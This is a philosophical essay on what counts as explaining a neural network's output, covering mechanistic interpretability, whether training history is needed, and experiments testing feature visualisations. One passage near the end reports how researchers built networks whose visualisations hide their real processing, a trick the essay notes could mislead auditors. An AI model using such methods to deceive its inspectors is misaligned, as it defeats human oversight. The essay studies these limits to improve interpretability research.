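Millière and Buckner (2024) take a much harder line in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They grant that one could in principle write out a language model as "a giant composite function", a very long sequence of mathematical operations, but argue that on its own this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. Like the new mechanists, they want to know how the parts of the mechanism produce the behaviour. They use the term Re-description Fallacy for the mistake of thinking that describing a language model as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication can settle what it is capable of. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have likewise remarked that a full description of a network doesn't give anyone an understanding of it.

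The snow classifier is a difficult case for this view because its composite function is one line long and seems to explain its outputs very well. Erasmus and colleagues could ask how many weights someone would have to add before the function stopped explaining the outputs, and any number would be arbitrary.

The best answer, I think, would concern vocabulary rather than length, and a variant of the classifier brings this out.

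Suppose someone rebuilds the model to work from 10,000 pixels instead of two named features. The calculation now consists of many thousands of products, with no term for snow. The owner could still recalculate the output after darkening any pixel, but to learn that snow matters, someone would have to find a pattern in the numbers that is not written out in the calculation. Zednik (2019) makes a similar point in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. Deep networks often learn to represent abstract properties that do not correspond neatly to single weights, and these representations are arguably more useful than the weights for explaining behaviour.

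Millière and Buckner are therefore right that the composite function leaves out something an explanation should provide, but calling it "useless" is too strong. Anyone with the function can calculate what the network would have done with any other input or weights, and researchers rely on this when they search for the mechanism.

### Understanding in place of explanation

Nobody in this debate thinks people can follow the whole calculation for a large network. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) concludes that researchers should stop seeking explanations in the traditional sense and seek understanding instead.

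His main reason is that an explanation has to be true, and nobody has the access to a deep network that a true explanation requires. He argues that developers introduce randomness during training, and that even a person who inspects every weight cannot trace an output to particular causal paths. This argument treats two separate problems as one. Randomness in training affects which weights a network ends up with, but once the weights of an ordinary classifier are fixed, the same image gives the same output. An engineer who lists the weights and calculates the output from them has made only true statements. The engineer still lacks a way to find the important paths through the network, which is the difficulty of understanding that Erasmus and colleagues describe.

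Páez is more convincing when he argues that people can understand things through representations that are not strictly true. A subway map distorts the distances between stations but helps passengers understand the system, provided it has the right lines, stations and intersections. An engineer can use Newtonian physics, which is strictly speaking false, to understand why a bridge collapsed. Páez thinks simplified models of a neural network could work the same way. He also objects to calling every such aid an explanation, because the word would then mean only "whatever helps". Erasmus and colleagues, by contrast, hold that understanding requires an explanation.

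Páez requires more than a feeling of understanding. He compares knowing only which inputs go with which outputs to trusting an oracle, because the pattern may fail when conditions change. The snow classifier labelled 96% of its training pictures correctly, and someone who knew only this might expect it to do as well in summer. With no snow on the ground, it would label every animal a husky and be right half the time if wolves and huskies were equally common. Anyone who understood the role of the snow weight could have predicted this.

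### Who is asking

Understanding and the usefulness of an answer both depend on the person. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes the correct answer to a question from a good answer for a particular audience, and recommends that AI researchers aim for the good answer.

Zednik works out in more detail what different audiences need. He follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque *to someone* if that person does not know every element of it that is relevant to their purposes. Zednik's example is a program that estimates the risk of lending money to an applicant. A bank teller needs to know what to enter and what comes out. A colleague in the back office who receives the value 0.794 needs to know that it indicates a high risk. The applicant wants to know which factors counted, and a regulator wants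 to know whether a foreign place of birth raised the estimate.

Zednik uses a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr to say that the teller asks *what* the system does and the others ask *why*. Answering "why" in this sense means relating the system's numbers to things in the world, such as income and debt, and to the regularities the system has learned among them. This requires "looking out" at the environment rather than inside the program. A calculation from the weights contains only numbers, so it does not answer the "why" question.

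Zednik's "why" covers both the output question and the origin question. The regulator can find out whether the place of birth affected one applicant's estimate by changing that entry and rerunning the finished program. To find out why the program learned to use the place of birth, the regulator would have to look at the records of earlier borrowers.

Since people want different things from an explanation, *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes keeping a single auditable record of what anyone finds out about a model and updating it for as long as the model is in use.

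Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, discusses people who need to judge whether a decision was justified. He observes that when a city council bans tall buildings, a statement of what the majority believed and wanted would be much more helpful than scans of the members' brains. He recommends explaining networks in the same way, an approach he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever this makes its behaviour easier to predict. Zerilli does not claim that networks literally have beliefs.

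One of Zerilli's examples is a real classifier of wolves and huskies. It labelled a picture as a wolf because it used snow as a sign of a wolf, and the picture had snow in it. That explanation is enough to show that the classification was unjustified, and a complete mathematical account would only obscure this. Such explanations can be very short and still predict well. Zerilli mentions an American tool for assessing the risk of reoffending that used 137 variables, although the offender's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict its results. He accepts that engineers need deeper explanations when a system malfunctions, and that a reviewer may know the reason for a system's output and still not know how to judge it.

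For Zerilli, then, an explanation of a decision should be brief and should predict the system's behaviour. An explanation can meet both conditions without answering the output question. Zerilli considers a model that uses criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race, but not race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately, and he calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable. It may well reveal something important about the model's effects. But race makes no difference to the score once criminal history and age are fixed, so it is not why the model gave a particular prisoner a high score.

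### Causes or mathematics

Two of the four accounts of the mammogram classifier describe causes. But Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that a network contains no causes, because it is a mathematical object. Software is a specification that many different computers can carry out. If faulty memory makes one of them display the wrong answer, the fault is in that computer and the network is unchanged. So the signals that Erasmus and colleagues call causal interactions are, strictly speaking, steps in a calculation.

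Buijsman nevertheless keeps most of Woodward's account. The output still depends on the input, because a different input could have given a different output, and the network depends on its training data in the same way. But he can no longer easily explain why the input explains the output and not the reverse, because one can often reason from the result of a calculation back to its starting point. Some programs calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen output. The claim that the husky would have been on grass if the output had been "husky" may then be as true as the claim that the output would have been "husky" if the dog had been on grass.

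Buijsman argues that the order of the steps gives the explanation its direction. Any computer that runs the network must have the input before it can calculate the output, and overwriting the output does not change the input. He acknowledges that this reintroduces causation, because the order of the steps is a causal order in the computer that carries them out.

The choice between the two views makes little difference in the husky example. The explanation of why a certain computer displayed "wolf" this afternoon is causal, and would have to include any memory fault. If the question is why the classifier gives 0.911 for such pictures, the answer is mathematical. As long as the computer works properly, both answers use the same facts about the snow and the weights.

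Mathematics matters more for explaining facts about networks in general. Researchers have proved that, outside a few special cases, no predictor can simultaneously satisfy three common statistical definitions of fairness between two groups. This explains why a system that is perfectly fair by one definition falls short by another. The explanation does not use any network's weights, and a complete calculation of one network's output would not reveal it.

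### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that a complete calculation is always available. They call it the "straightforward explanation" and note that it formally proves that the network gives a particular output for a particular input. They think it is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. But they also think that a network which performs well on new data contains a better one. The world has regularities, and so do the data collected from it. A network can do well on unfamiliar inputs only by learning some of these regularities, and the structure it forms should have a shorter description than a list of all the operations.

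They call the ideal description of a network's behaviour in terms of this structure its *ur-explanation*, and they see the task of interpretability as extracting it. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the network's activations. Matching only the final outputs is not enough, so the table of the snow classifier's four probabilities would not qualify.

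By this measure, though, the straightforward explanation is perfectly faithful, since it reproduces every activation exactly. Only its length and obscurity make it worse than the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that each network has a single ur-explanation, which is in tension with their view that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and how they want to use the explanation.

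Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the claim that the structure is really there by adapting an argument for believing in unobservable scientific entities. Theories that mention electrons make such accurate predictions that it would be a miracle if electrons did not exist. Likewise, they argue, the success of neural networks would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to things in the world. The snow classifier shows how little this argument may establish in a particular case. Its snow input corresponds to something real, but its success depends on where the photographers found their wolves and hardly at all on what wolves look like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

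Their view also assumes that people could understand the structure once it was found. They call this assumption Explanatory Optimism, and its weaker form holds that humans can understand most of a network's important behaviour. They offer no argument for it, and suggest that researchers should consider changing direction if someone disproves it. A network might instead rely on what they call alien concepts, which no human could ever grasp. Its outputs would still follow from its weights, and Erasmus and colleagues would still call the derivation an explanation, but nobody could turn it into one that people understand.

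## The argument that interpretability only moves the question back to training

Suppose researchers find the kind of structure that Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for, such as a unit inside an image classifier that responds to snow and raises the score for "wolf". A critic can accept the finding and still ask why the network has that unit, since no engineer put it there.

In numbered steps, the critic's argument is:

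1. To explain an output is to say why it occurred.
2. Interpretability methods say what the parts of a network respond to or compute.
3. The fact that the network has parts that respond to or compute these things itself needs an explanation.
4. Only an account of training can explain that fact.

The conclusion is that interpretability methods do not explain outputs and only move the question back to training. If the argument is sound, it applies to heat maps, feature visualisations and circuits. It also applies to the complete calculation that Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation, because training set the weights in that calculation too.

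### What the critics have published

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, published *Interpretability Creationism* in The Gradient in 2023. She calls a method creationist if it examines only the finished model and ignores how it developed. She opens with the example of the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Europeans long believed that the nesting bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg, and came to see the bird as tricked only when they took an evolutionary view.

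The essay is mainly about evidence. A researcher who sees only the finished network may notice a tidy pattern and invent a purpose for it. The pattern might instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that the network never uses.

In one of Saphra's examples, some researchers claim that language models represent two words more similarly when the words are close in a sentence's grammatical structure, which suggests that the models have learned that structure. But grammatically close words such as "football" and "match" also occur together more often than words such as "uncle" and "football", and that could produce the same pattern. Saphra thinks that training history favours the grammatical account for some models. These models learn links between nearby words first, and they learn longer links more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

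She accepts that some questions can be answered without studying training. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood without any theory of evolution, she notes, and researchers can establish from a finished model that certain neurons respond to certain properties. She also grants that watching a network train is not enough to support causal claims, which require interventions. She proposes that researchers run their usual analysis on several snapshots from training as well as on the final model.

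In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that most researchers try to work out how a model works, whereas she asks why it works that way. They might find a neuron that becomes active when the model is about to write French, and might even show that increasing its activation produces more French. In her view, this still doesn't explain why the model works as it does.

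Saphra also co-wrote *Position*, in which Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticise a broader attitude they call "fix it in post", after the film-makers' habit of leaving problems for post-production. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the bias in the model remained. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why such behaviour develops.

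They accept that asking why a model gave a certain output to a certain input "certainly has some utility", for instance to companies that need to vouch for their products, but as science they call it "fundamentally limited". They also write that most work on circuits is descriptive and neglects the "ultimate cause" of the structures it finds. (Whether circuits only describe depends on what experiments on them can establish.)

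These critics are interpretability researchers themselves. Saphra and Biderman both contributed to the survey by Barez and colleagues, which defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn "and why they behave as they do". Neither the essay nor the position paper says that the output question has no answer until someone studies the training. The numbered argument is therefore stronger than the one these critics defend, but some of their remarks are easy to read that way, such as Saphra's comment to Quanta that people who don't understand a model's origins don't understand "why anything works".

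### Starting from unexplained facts

The third premise is that the presence of such parts in the network also needs an explanation. This is true if it means only that one can sensibly ask why the network has them. But the conclusion follows only if the premise means that the parts cannot explain anything until someone has explained them.

Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, gives a good reason to reject this argument. The same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon takes as long to spin once on its axis as to orbit the earth. One can then ask why the two periods are equal, but that is a different question, and the explanation is good even if nobody can answer it. Almost every answer to a why-question invites another, so if people could use only facts they had already explained, they could never explain anything.

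Lipton uses this regress of whys to test several ideas about what understanding is. The regress is a problem for the idea that understanding something means finding it familiar, at least if only familiar things can explain and familiar things are already understood. The idea that understanding an event means knowing about its causes avoids this problem, because one can know that C caused E without knowing what caused C. Similarly, one can know that the snow weight made the classifier output "wolf" without knowing where the weight came from.

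If the third premise were true in the strong sense, explanations based on training would fail too. The snow classifier has a large snow weight because snow was far more common in the wolf pictures than in the husky pictures. That may be because the photographers looked for wolves in winter. If the snow weight cannot explain the output because the weight came from the pictures, then the pictures cannot explain the weight, because they came from the photographers' habits.

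Biderman and colleagues themselves write that every scientific theory must treat something as primitive, and that a deeper theory explains the primitives of a shallower one. For example, one theory may start from the inheritance of eye colour, and a deeper one from the inheritance of genes that control the relevant proteins. By the same reasoning, a theory of a network's outputs may start from its weights.

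Going further back in the causal history does not always improve an explanation either. Lipton, for example, is not satisfied if his students explain a late essay by starting with the Big Bang.

The critics' complaint is fair against one kind of answer. In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep. Suppose a researcher says that a network output "wolf" because it contains a wolf detector, but knows only that this detector is active whenever the network outputs "wolf". That answer is about as empty as the student's. Learning how the detector formed would not improve the answer, which lacks information about how the detector works or what activates it. The snow weight supplies such information, since it implies that the classifier would have labelled the same dog correctly on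 a lawn.

### A classifier without a history

Suppose an engineer who has never seen the training pictures takes an untrained unit and happens to type in 6.36, 1.69 and −4.03 as its weights. The resulting classifier calls the short-muzzled husky on snow a wolf, as the trained one does, and agrees with it on every other picture. Training cannot explain this classifier's output, because nobody trained it, but the snow and the weights do explain it.

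In van Fraassen's terms, the weights and the input screen off the history from the output:

P(output | weights, input, history) = P(output | weights, input).

So an answer to the output question need not mention training, though training may still have contributed to the trained classifier's output. Van Fraassen warned that an answer can still explain when another screens it off, and the model trained on pictures in which snow was equally common for both animals labelled the same husky correctly.

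A defender of training could even swap the weights and the history in the equation. The snow classifier's weights all start at zero and its training involves no randomness, so its complete history determines its final weights. The history and the photograph therefore determine the output, and knowing the weights as well changes no probabilities. In this case the history screens off the weights, just as the weights screen off the history.

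Interventions of Woodward's kind give a reason to prefer the weights over the training history as an explanation. If an engineer sets the snow weight to zero after training, the output for the husky changes even though the history does not. If someone instead changes the history without changing the weights, for example by adding a second copy of every training picture, the output stays the same, because the history affects the output only through the weights.

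None of this answers Saphra's worry about evidence, because a fact can be a good reason to believe an explanation without being part of it. Lipton gives the example of a computer adviser who tells you your hard disc is badly fragmented. Her word is an excellent reason to believe it, but it doesn't explain why the disc is fragmented.

Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* uses history in this way, as evidence for what a trait does now. The prinia is an African bird whose eggs carry swirls and speckles unique to each mother. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they let the prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. One piece of evidence for his view is that when birds with such markings spread to islands without these parasites, later generations gradually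 lose the markings.

Training history can play the same role for networks, and Barez and colleagues likewise treat learning dynamics partly as a tool for finding mechanisms. Saphra's 2023 essay describes a case from her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the classifiers fell into clusters that handled new text differently. The clusters might have been different kinds of model, or one might have contained models at an earlier stage. Snapshots from training settled the question by showing that some models did move to the better cluster, but others became more firmly fixed in their own.

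Saphra also explains how tests on a finished network can mislead. A part that was useful early in training may no longer serve its original purpose, but removing it still does damage because other parts have become entangled with it. A researcher who saw the damage would wrongly conclude that the network still uses the part for that purpose. This is a strong reason to look at training, but the researcher's mistake is about what the part does now, which is a fact about the finished network.

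### Warblers, songbirds and garage doors

Saphra's contrast between how and why has a precedent in biology. In 1961, Ernst Mayr wrote that functional biologists ask "how?" and evolutionary biologists ask "why?", in the sense of "how come?". His example was a warbler in New Hampshire that began flying south on the night of 25 August. It left that night because shorter days had made it ready to migrate and a mass of cold air had arrived. It also left because it eats insects and would starve there in winter, and because its species had evolved to respond to such signals. A screech owl nesting nearby, whose species had not evolved this response, stayed.

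Mayr called the short days and the cold air *proximate* causes, and the lack of winter food and the inherited constitution *ultimate* causes. He considered all four equally legitimate. According to *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, he held that proximate and ultimate causes address different questions and are not alternatives. A biologist who traces the warbler's departure to the cold air has explained something, even without mentioning evolution. By analogy, the snow and the snow weight are proximate causes of the output "wolf", and the training pictures are something like an ultimate cause. The error in the numbered argument is to treat an ultimate cause as the only possible answer to a question about proximate causes.

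Biologists have since criticised Mayr's division. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, object that "ultimate cause" confuses what a trait is for with how it evolved. Birds migrate to reach food, but the food at the end of the journey cannot cause them to set off. They set off because past selection favoured birds that responded to the right signals. According to *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, Haig also thinks biologists have confused the distinction between immediate and historical causes with the distinction between mechanism and function.

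The same mistake is easy to make about networks. "The unit responds to snow in order to recognise wolves" describes the unit's function at most. Training produced the unit through a long series of adjustments, each of which reduced the loss.

Laland and colleagues also reject Mayr's view that what happens within an animal's lifetime is only a proximate cause. A peahen's preferences affect her choice of mate and also exert selection on peacocks' plumage. The feedback is more direct in a network, because each adjustment during training depends on the network's current output. The snow classifier's first step raises the probability for a long-muzzled wolf on snow from 0.50 to 0.58, so that picture changes the weights less at the second step. A full account of training therefore has to include what the network computed along the way.

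*Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* defends Mayr's distinction by arguing that the idea of such feedback presupposes it. Both sides agree that biologists should not confuse the two kinds of explanation, so the dispute over Mayr's terms does not support the numbered argument.

Laland and colleagues prefer four questions that the animal behaviour researcher Niko Tinbergen distinguished in 1963. If someone asks why a songbird sings in spring, a biologist might describe the hormones and nerve cells that produce the song (mechanism), how the young bird learned it from older ones (development), how singing arose among the bird's ancestors (evolution), or how it attracts mates (function).

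*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts the four questions to AI. A network's development includes its training data and method, and its evolution includes the incentives, such as market forces, that shaped which kinds of model people build. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares studying a finished model to anatomy and studying its training to embryology.

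Biderman and colleagues call training the "ultimate cause" of a network's structures, but if training is like an animal's development, Mayr would have called it a proximate cause. Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution. It is safer to ask separately what produces a network's output and how its structures arose than to argue about which biological process training resembles.

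The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a distinction that suits networks better, because it applies to a single device. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates it with a friend's garage door that suddenly opens as the day gets warmer. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and sends current to the door's motor. The warmth is the *triggering* cause. A *structuring* cause would explain why a thermostat controls the garage door at all. Perhaps the friend wanted to cool the house or let the dog out, or wired it up as a joke.

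If a guest asks why the door opened just then, the answer has to mention the warmth and the strip. The dog doesn't explain the timing, since the friend had the same dog an hour earlier. Likewise, the snow classifier's training pictures cannot by themselves explain why it labelled this husky a wolf, because it had the same training when it labelled other huskies correctly. The explanation also has to mention the snow in the photograph.

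The weights are hard to place in Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. One can describe them as part of the process that the photograph triggers, like the strip and the wires. But in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) writes that moving a mouse triggers a cursor's movement, and that hardware and programming are the structuring causes. The weights are a network's nearest equivalent to programming, so on this usage a structuring explanation can stop at them without going back to training.

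Dretske gives history a role that weights cannot fill. He wanted to know how a state inside an animal can represent something. In Lockery and Stich's account of his theory, a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some brain state accompanies the light from the start. Training then makes this state cause the pressing, and does so because the state indicates that the light is on. Dretske holds that the state thereby gains the function of indicating the light, and so comes to represent it.

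If this is right, a unit that got its weights by accident could produce the same outputs as a trained one without representing anything. The claim that a neuron represents French would be partly about the past, unlike the claim that it makes French words more likely. Lockery and Stich think that Dretske's theory is useful for animal psychology but a poor model of human thought. Whether it applies to neural networks is at least as uncertain.

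### One account for many models

Biderman and colleagues have a better argument for studying training. An account of the training process applies to every model the process produces, whereas an explanation based on weights applies only to the model with those weights.

The snow classifier shows what such an account can add. Let *p* be the share of wolf pictures with snow and *q* the share of husky pictures with snow. If everything else about the training stays the same, the snow weight ends up at

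ln [ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ],

and the score of a short-muzzled animal on snow at

ln(p / q) − 0.85.

With p = 0.96 and q = 0.04, the formulas give the earlier values of 6.36 and 2.33. They also show that the classifier would call the husky a wolf only if snow were more than about 2.3 times as common in the wolf pictures as in the husky pictures. If snow had appeared in 60% of the wolf pictures and 40% of the husky pictures, the classifier would have labelled the dog correctly. Nobody could work this out from the three finished weights alone.

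In Woodward's terms, this explanation is deeper than one that starts from the weights because it shows that the output also depends on how common snow was in the training pictures, not because it covers more models.

It also helps with repairs. Suppose the owner wants the classifier to ignore snow, and an engineer sets the snow weight to zero. The bias is still −4.03, so even a long muzzle gives a score of only 1.69 − 4.03 = −2.34, and the classifier labels every animal a husky. Training on pictures in which snow is equally common for both animals also changes the bias to −0.85, and the new classifier labels 70% of those pictures correctly. Biderman and colleagues expect this sort of trouble from repairs made after training. Still, an engineer who had studied how the weights work together could have set the better bias by hand.

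The reply from generality is weaker for larger networks because, as Biderman and colleagues themselves point out, even high-level findings about such networks can vary with the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights. Sometimes the overall mechanism stays the same across models while the neurons that carry it out change, and sometimes the mechanism itself varies.

Suppose that three out of ten training runs on the same pictures produce networks that rely on snow, and the other seven produce networks that rely on the animal's shape. An account of the training process could explain this proportion, but the husky's owner could not use it to work out which kind of network had labelled the dog. Someone could find out by examining the network, or from a complete record of the training run, including its seed. But an explanation based on that record would apply only to that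 run, so it would lose the generality that made the account of training attractive.

Biderman and colleagues do not regard chance as an obstacle to theory. They point out that thermodynamics and genetics successfully use statistics to study random processes, and they want researchers to describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same from run to run. That is a sensible aim for a science of training, but answering the owner's question still requires studying the individual network.

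### What remains of the argument

The fourth premise is that only training explains why a network has the parts it has. This is false of the typed-in classifier, but nearly true of trained networks if "training" includes the developers' choice of data, loss and layout. Together with the harmless reading of the third premise, the fourth supports the weaker conclusion that research that examines only the finished network does not answer the origin question.

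Someone who knows only that the classifier relies on snow cannot say why it learned to rely on snow rather than muzzles, or whether a classifier trained on other pictures would do the same. Researchers who find a circuit in one model therefore need more evidence before claiming to know why models of that kind behave as they do. But if a heat map or a circuit fails to answer the output question, its description of the finished network must be at fault, and adding the training history would not by itself fix that.

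## What feature visualisations and saliency maps tell us

Researchers make feature visualisations and saliency maps with a calculation much like the one used in training, but they keep the weights fixed and compute the slope of some response in the network with respect to each pixel. They use these slopes to build an artificial image for a feature visualisation, or to draw a heat map over a real image for a saliency map.

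Feature visualisations and saliency maps don't show anything about training, but an explanation of a network's output doesn't have to. It does have to identify something the output depends on, and researchers have run several experiments to test whether these pictures do.

### From noise to an image

A feature visualisation starts as random noise. The network processes the noise, and the procedure computes which small change to each pixel would raise the activation of a chosen unit, makes all these changes at once, and repeats. The resulting image is often dreamlike and activates the unit very strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) took 2,560 steps per image and studied Inception-V1, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet.

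Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had earlier made such images for whole classes, such as "goose". In their method, the image I* is the one that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S(I) is the network's score for the class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how much this penalty counts. For a unit inside the network, its activation takes the place of the score. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score and not the probability, because the procedure can also raise a class's probability by making the other classes less likely.

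Their penalty only keeps the pixel values small, but Olah and colleagues found that the images need much stronger constraints. Without them, the procedure produces noise and very fine patterns that activate the unit but don't occur in real life. One remedy is to blur the image at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. A third is to use a second model that has learned what real images look like. Each remedy has a drawback. For example, blurring also discourages genuine edges, and with a second model it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study.

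For the snow classifier, we can find the visualisation with algebra, without starting from noise or optimising in steps. Simonyan and colleagues' formula is at its maximum when *snow* is 6.36/(2λ) and *muzzle* is 1.69/(2λ), so the visualisation of "wolf" contains 3.8 times as much snow as muzzle, whatever the value of λ. This accurately reflects the two weights but leaves out the bias. A classifier with the same weights and a bias of −7 would have the same visualisation, but it would give the short-muzzled husky on snow a score of −0.64 and correctly label it a husky.

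### What a unit is "looking for"

Olah and colleagues write that this method can show "what a model is really looking for". They compare it with the simpler method of collecting the photographs that most activate a unit. If all these photographs show dogs' faces, the unit might be responding to the eyes, the fur or the whole face. Optimisation should separate these possibilities, because it adds to the image only what raises the activation. In terms of the tests for explanations, they claim that the method finds difference-makers and leaves out what merely accompanies them.

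A single image can still mislead. One visualisation showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images for the same unit and optimised them to differ from one another. Some of these had no eyes, and the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

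A feature visualisation directly answers a *what*-question, namely what sort of image makes a unit respond most. It can also help to explain why the unit responded to a particular photograph, but only with evidence that the photograph contains the pattern in the visualisation and that this pattern raised the activation. The output question requires a further step, because a unit can respond strongly without affecting the output much. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a follow-up by the same Google team, acknowledged that the earlier work had not shown how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. A feature visualisation does not address the origin question. An image that maximises a unit's activation is no evidence that the unit has a purpose, although the phrase "looking for" suggests one.

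An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems raises a different objection. The procedure adjusts the pixels to activate the unit, but the researchers also adjust the procedure, and they keep the changes that make the images easier for people to interpret. The images are therefore poor evidence that networks learn features people can understand. The essay draws on psychologists' distinction between exploring data and testing a hypothesis with an analysis chosen in advance, and recommends treating feature visualisation as a valuable form of exploration.

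Whether the constraints do any harm depends on what the network does with fine patterns in real photographs. If these patterns never occur there, they can't explain the network's response to a photograph, and removing them loses nothing. But photographs may contain fine patterns that networks use and people don't notice, and the essay points out that nobody has ruled this out. If they do, the constraints would remove part of the explanation to make the rest intelligible.

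### Predicting a unit's response

People who have seen what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They worked with channels, which are sets of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either feature visualisations, made by Olah and colleagues' method, or ordinary photographs.

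In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with the feature visualisations and 92% of the time with the photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and participants who saw no reference images did little better. A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, and experts did no better than lay people. With only one reference image, participants chose correctly 65% of the time with visualisations and 73% with photographs.

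The test gives photographs an advantage because the new images were photographs too, and things that usually occur together in one set of photographs also occur together in another. Someone who has seen nine high-scoring pictures of wolves on snow can predict that a tenth will score highly, without knowing whether the classifier responds to the wolf or the snow.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. In one copy the patch was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it was where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. The 323 participants were recruited online,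 and each saw only one type of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |

Participants could have scored 63% without any reference images by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered. Two of the researchers who designed the task also took it, and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants.

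This comes close to Woodward's requirement that an explanation show how the outcome would have differed under an intervention. By this measure the visualisations provide a little explanatory information, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that they help people tell causes from mere correlates better than photographs do. The study covered one network and one patch size, and success varied a lot between channels. The patch was a large square, and a smaller one might have revealed an advantage.

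### Feathers, donuts and the Mona Lisa

People may predict poorly even when an image contains the right information, because they fail to extract it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for a fault in the images themselves. They began by building networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how the networks process photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues built a network with a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a donut. They added a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualisation in progress, which is easy because visualisations start as noise and never come to look like photographs. The unit copies the activation of an existing feather unit when the input is a photograph, and that of a donut unit otherwise. The same method can make a visualisation show the Mona Lisa.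 Applying it to the whole last layer of Inception-V1 reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method, which doesn't need a classifier, adds units that are inactive on photographs and switch on only at the extreme activations that visualisations reach. Geirhos and colleagues used it to give all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same visualisation, without changing the network's accuracy.

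A company could use such tricks to mislead an auditor, but most networks don't contain them, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They compared its activations in each layer for photographs and visualisations of the same classes. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third.

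Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. A good visualisation would not need a perfect score, since photographs of cats also share things like sofas, which it should leave out. They also accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But it is hard to see why a faithful visualisation would still score close to 0 more than halfway through the network.

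They also proved limits on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Let f be a unit's activation. Suppose someone has found the inputs that give its highest and lowest values, f_max and f_min, and knows both values. Without any further thought, that person can predict that every other input gives the midpoint, and will be wrong by at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. For any network, there is another that has the same visualisations but whose activations differ from the predictions by at least this much. The visualisations can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

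This limit holds even for something as simple as a weighted sum of two inputs. Take the snow classifier and swap its weights, so that snow has 1.69 and the muzzle 6.36. If inputs can only range from 0 to 1, both classifiers give their highest score, 4.03, to a long-muzzled animal on snow. Both give their lowest, −4.03, to a short-muzzled animal off snow. But the original classifier gives the short-muzzled husky on snow a score of 2.33, and the swapped one gives it −2.33. (Simonyan and colleagues' penalty would distinguish the two, because it makes the visualisation proportional to the weights, but that works only for weighted sums.)

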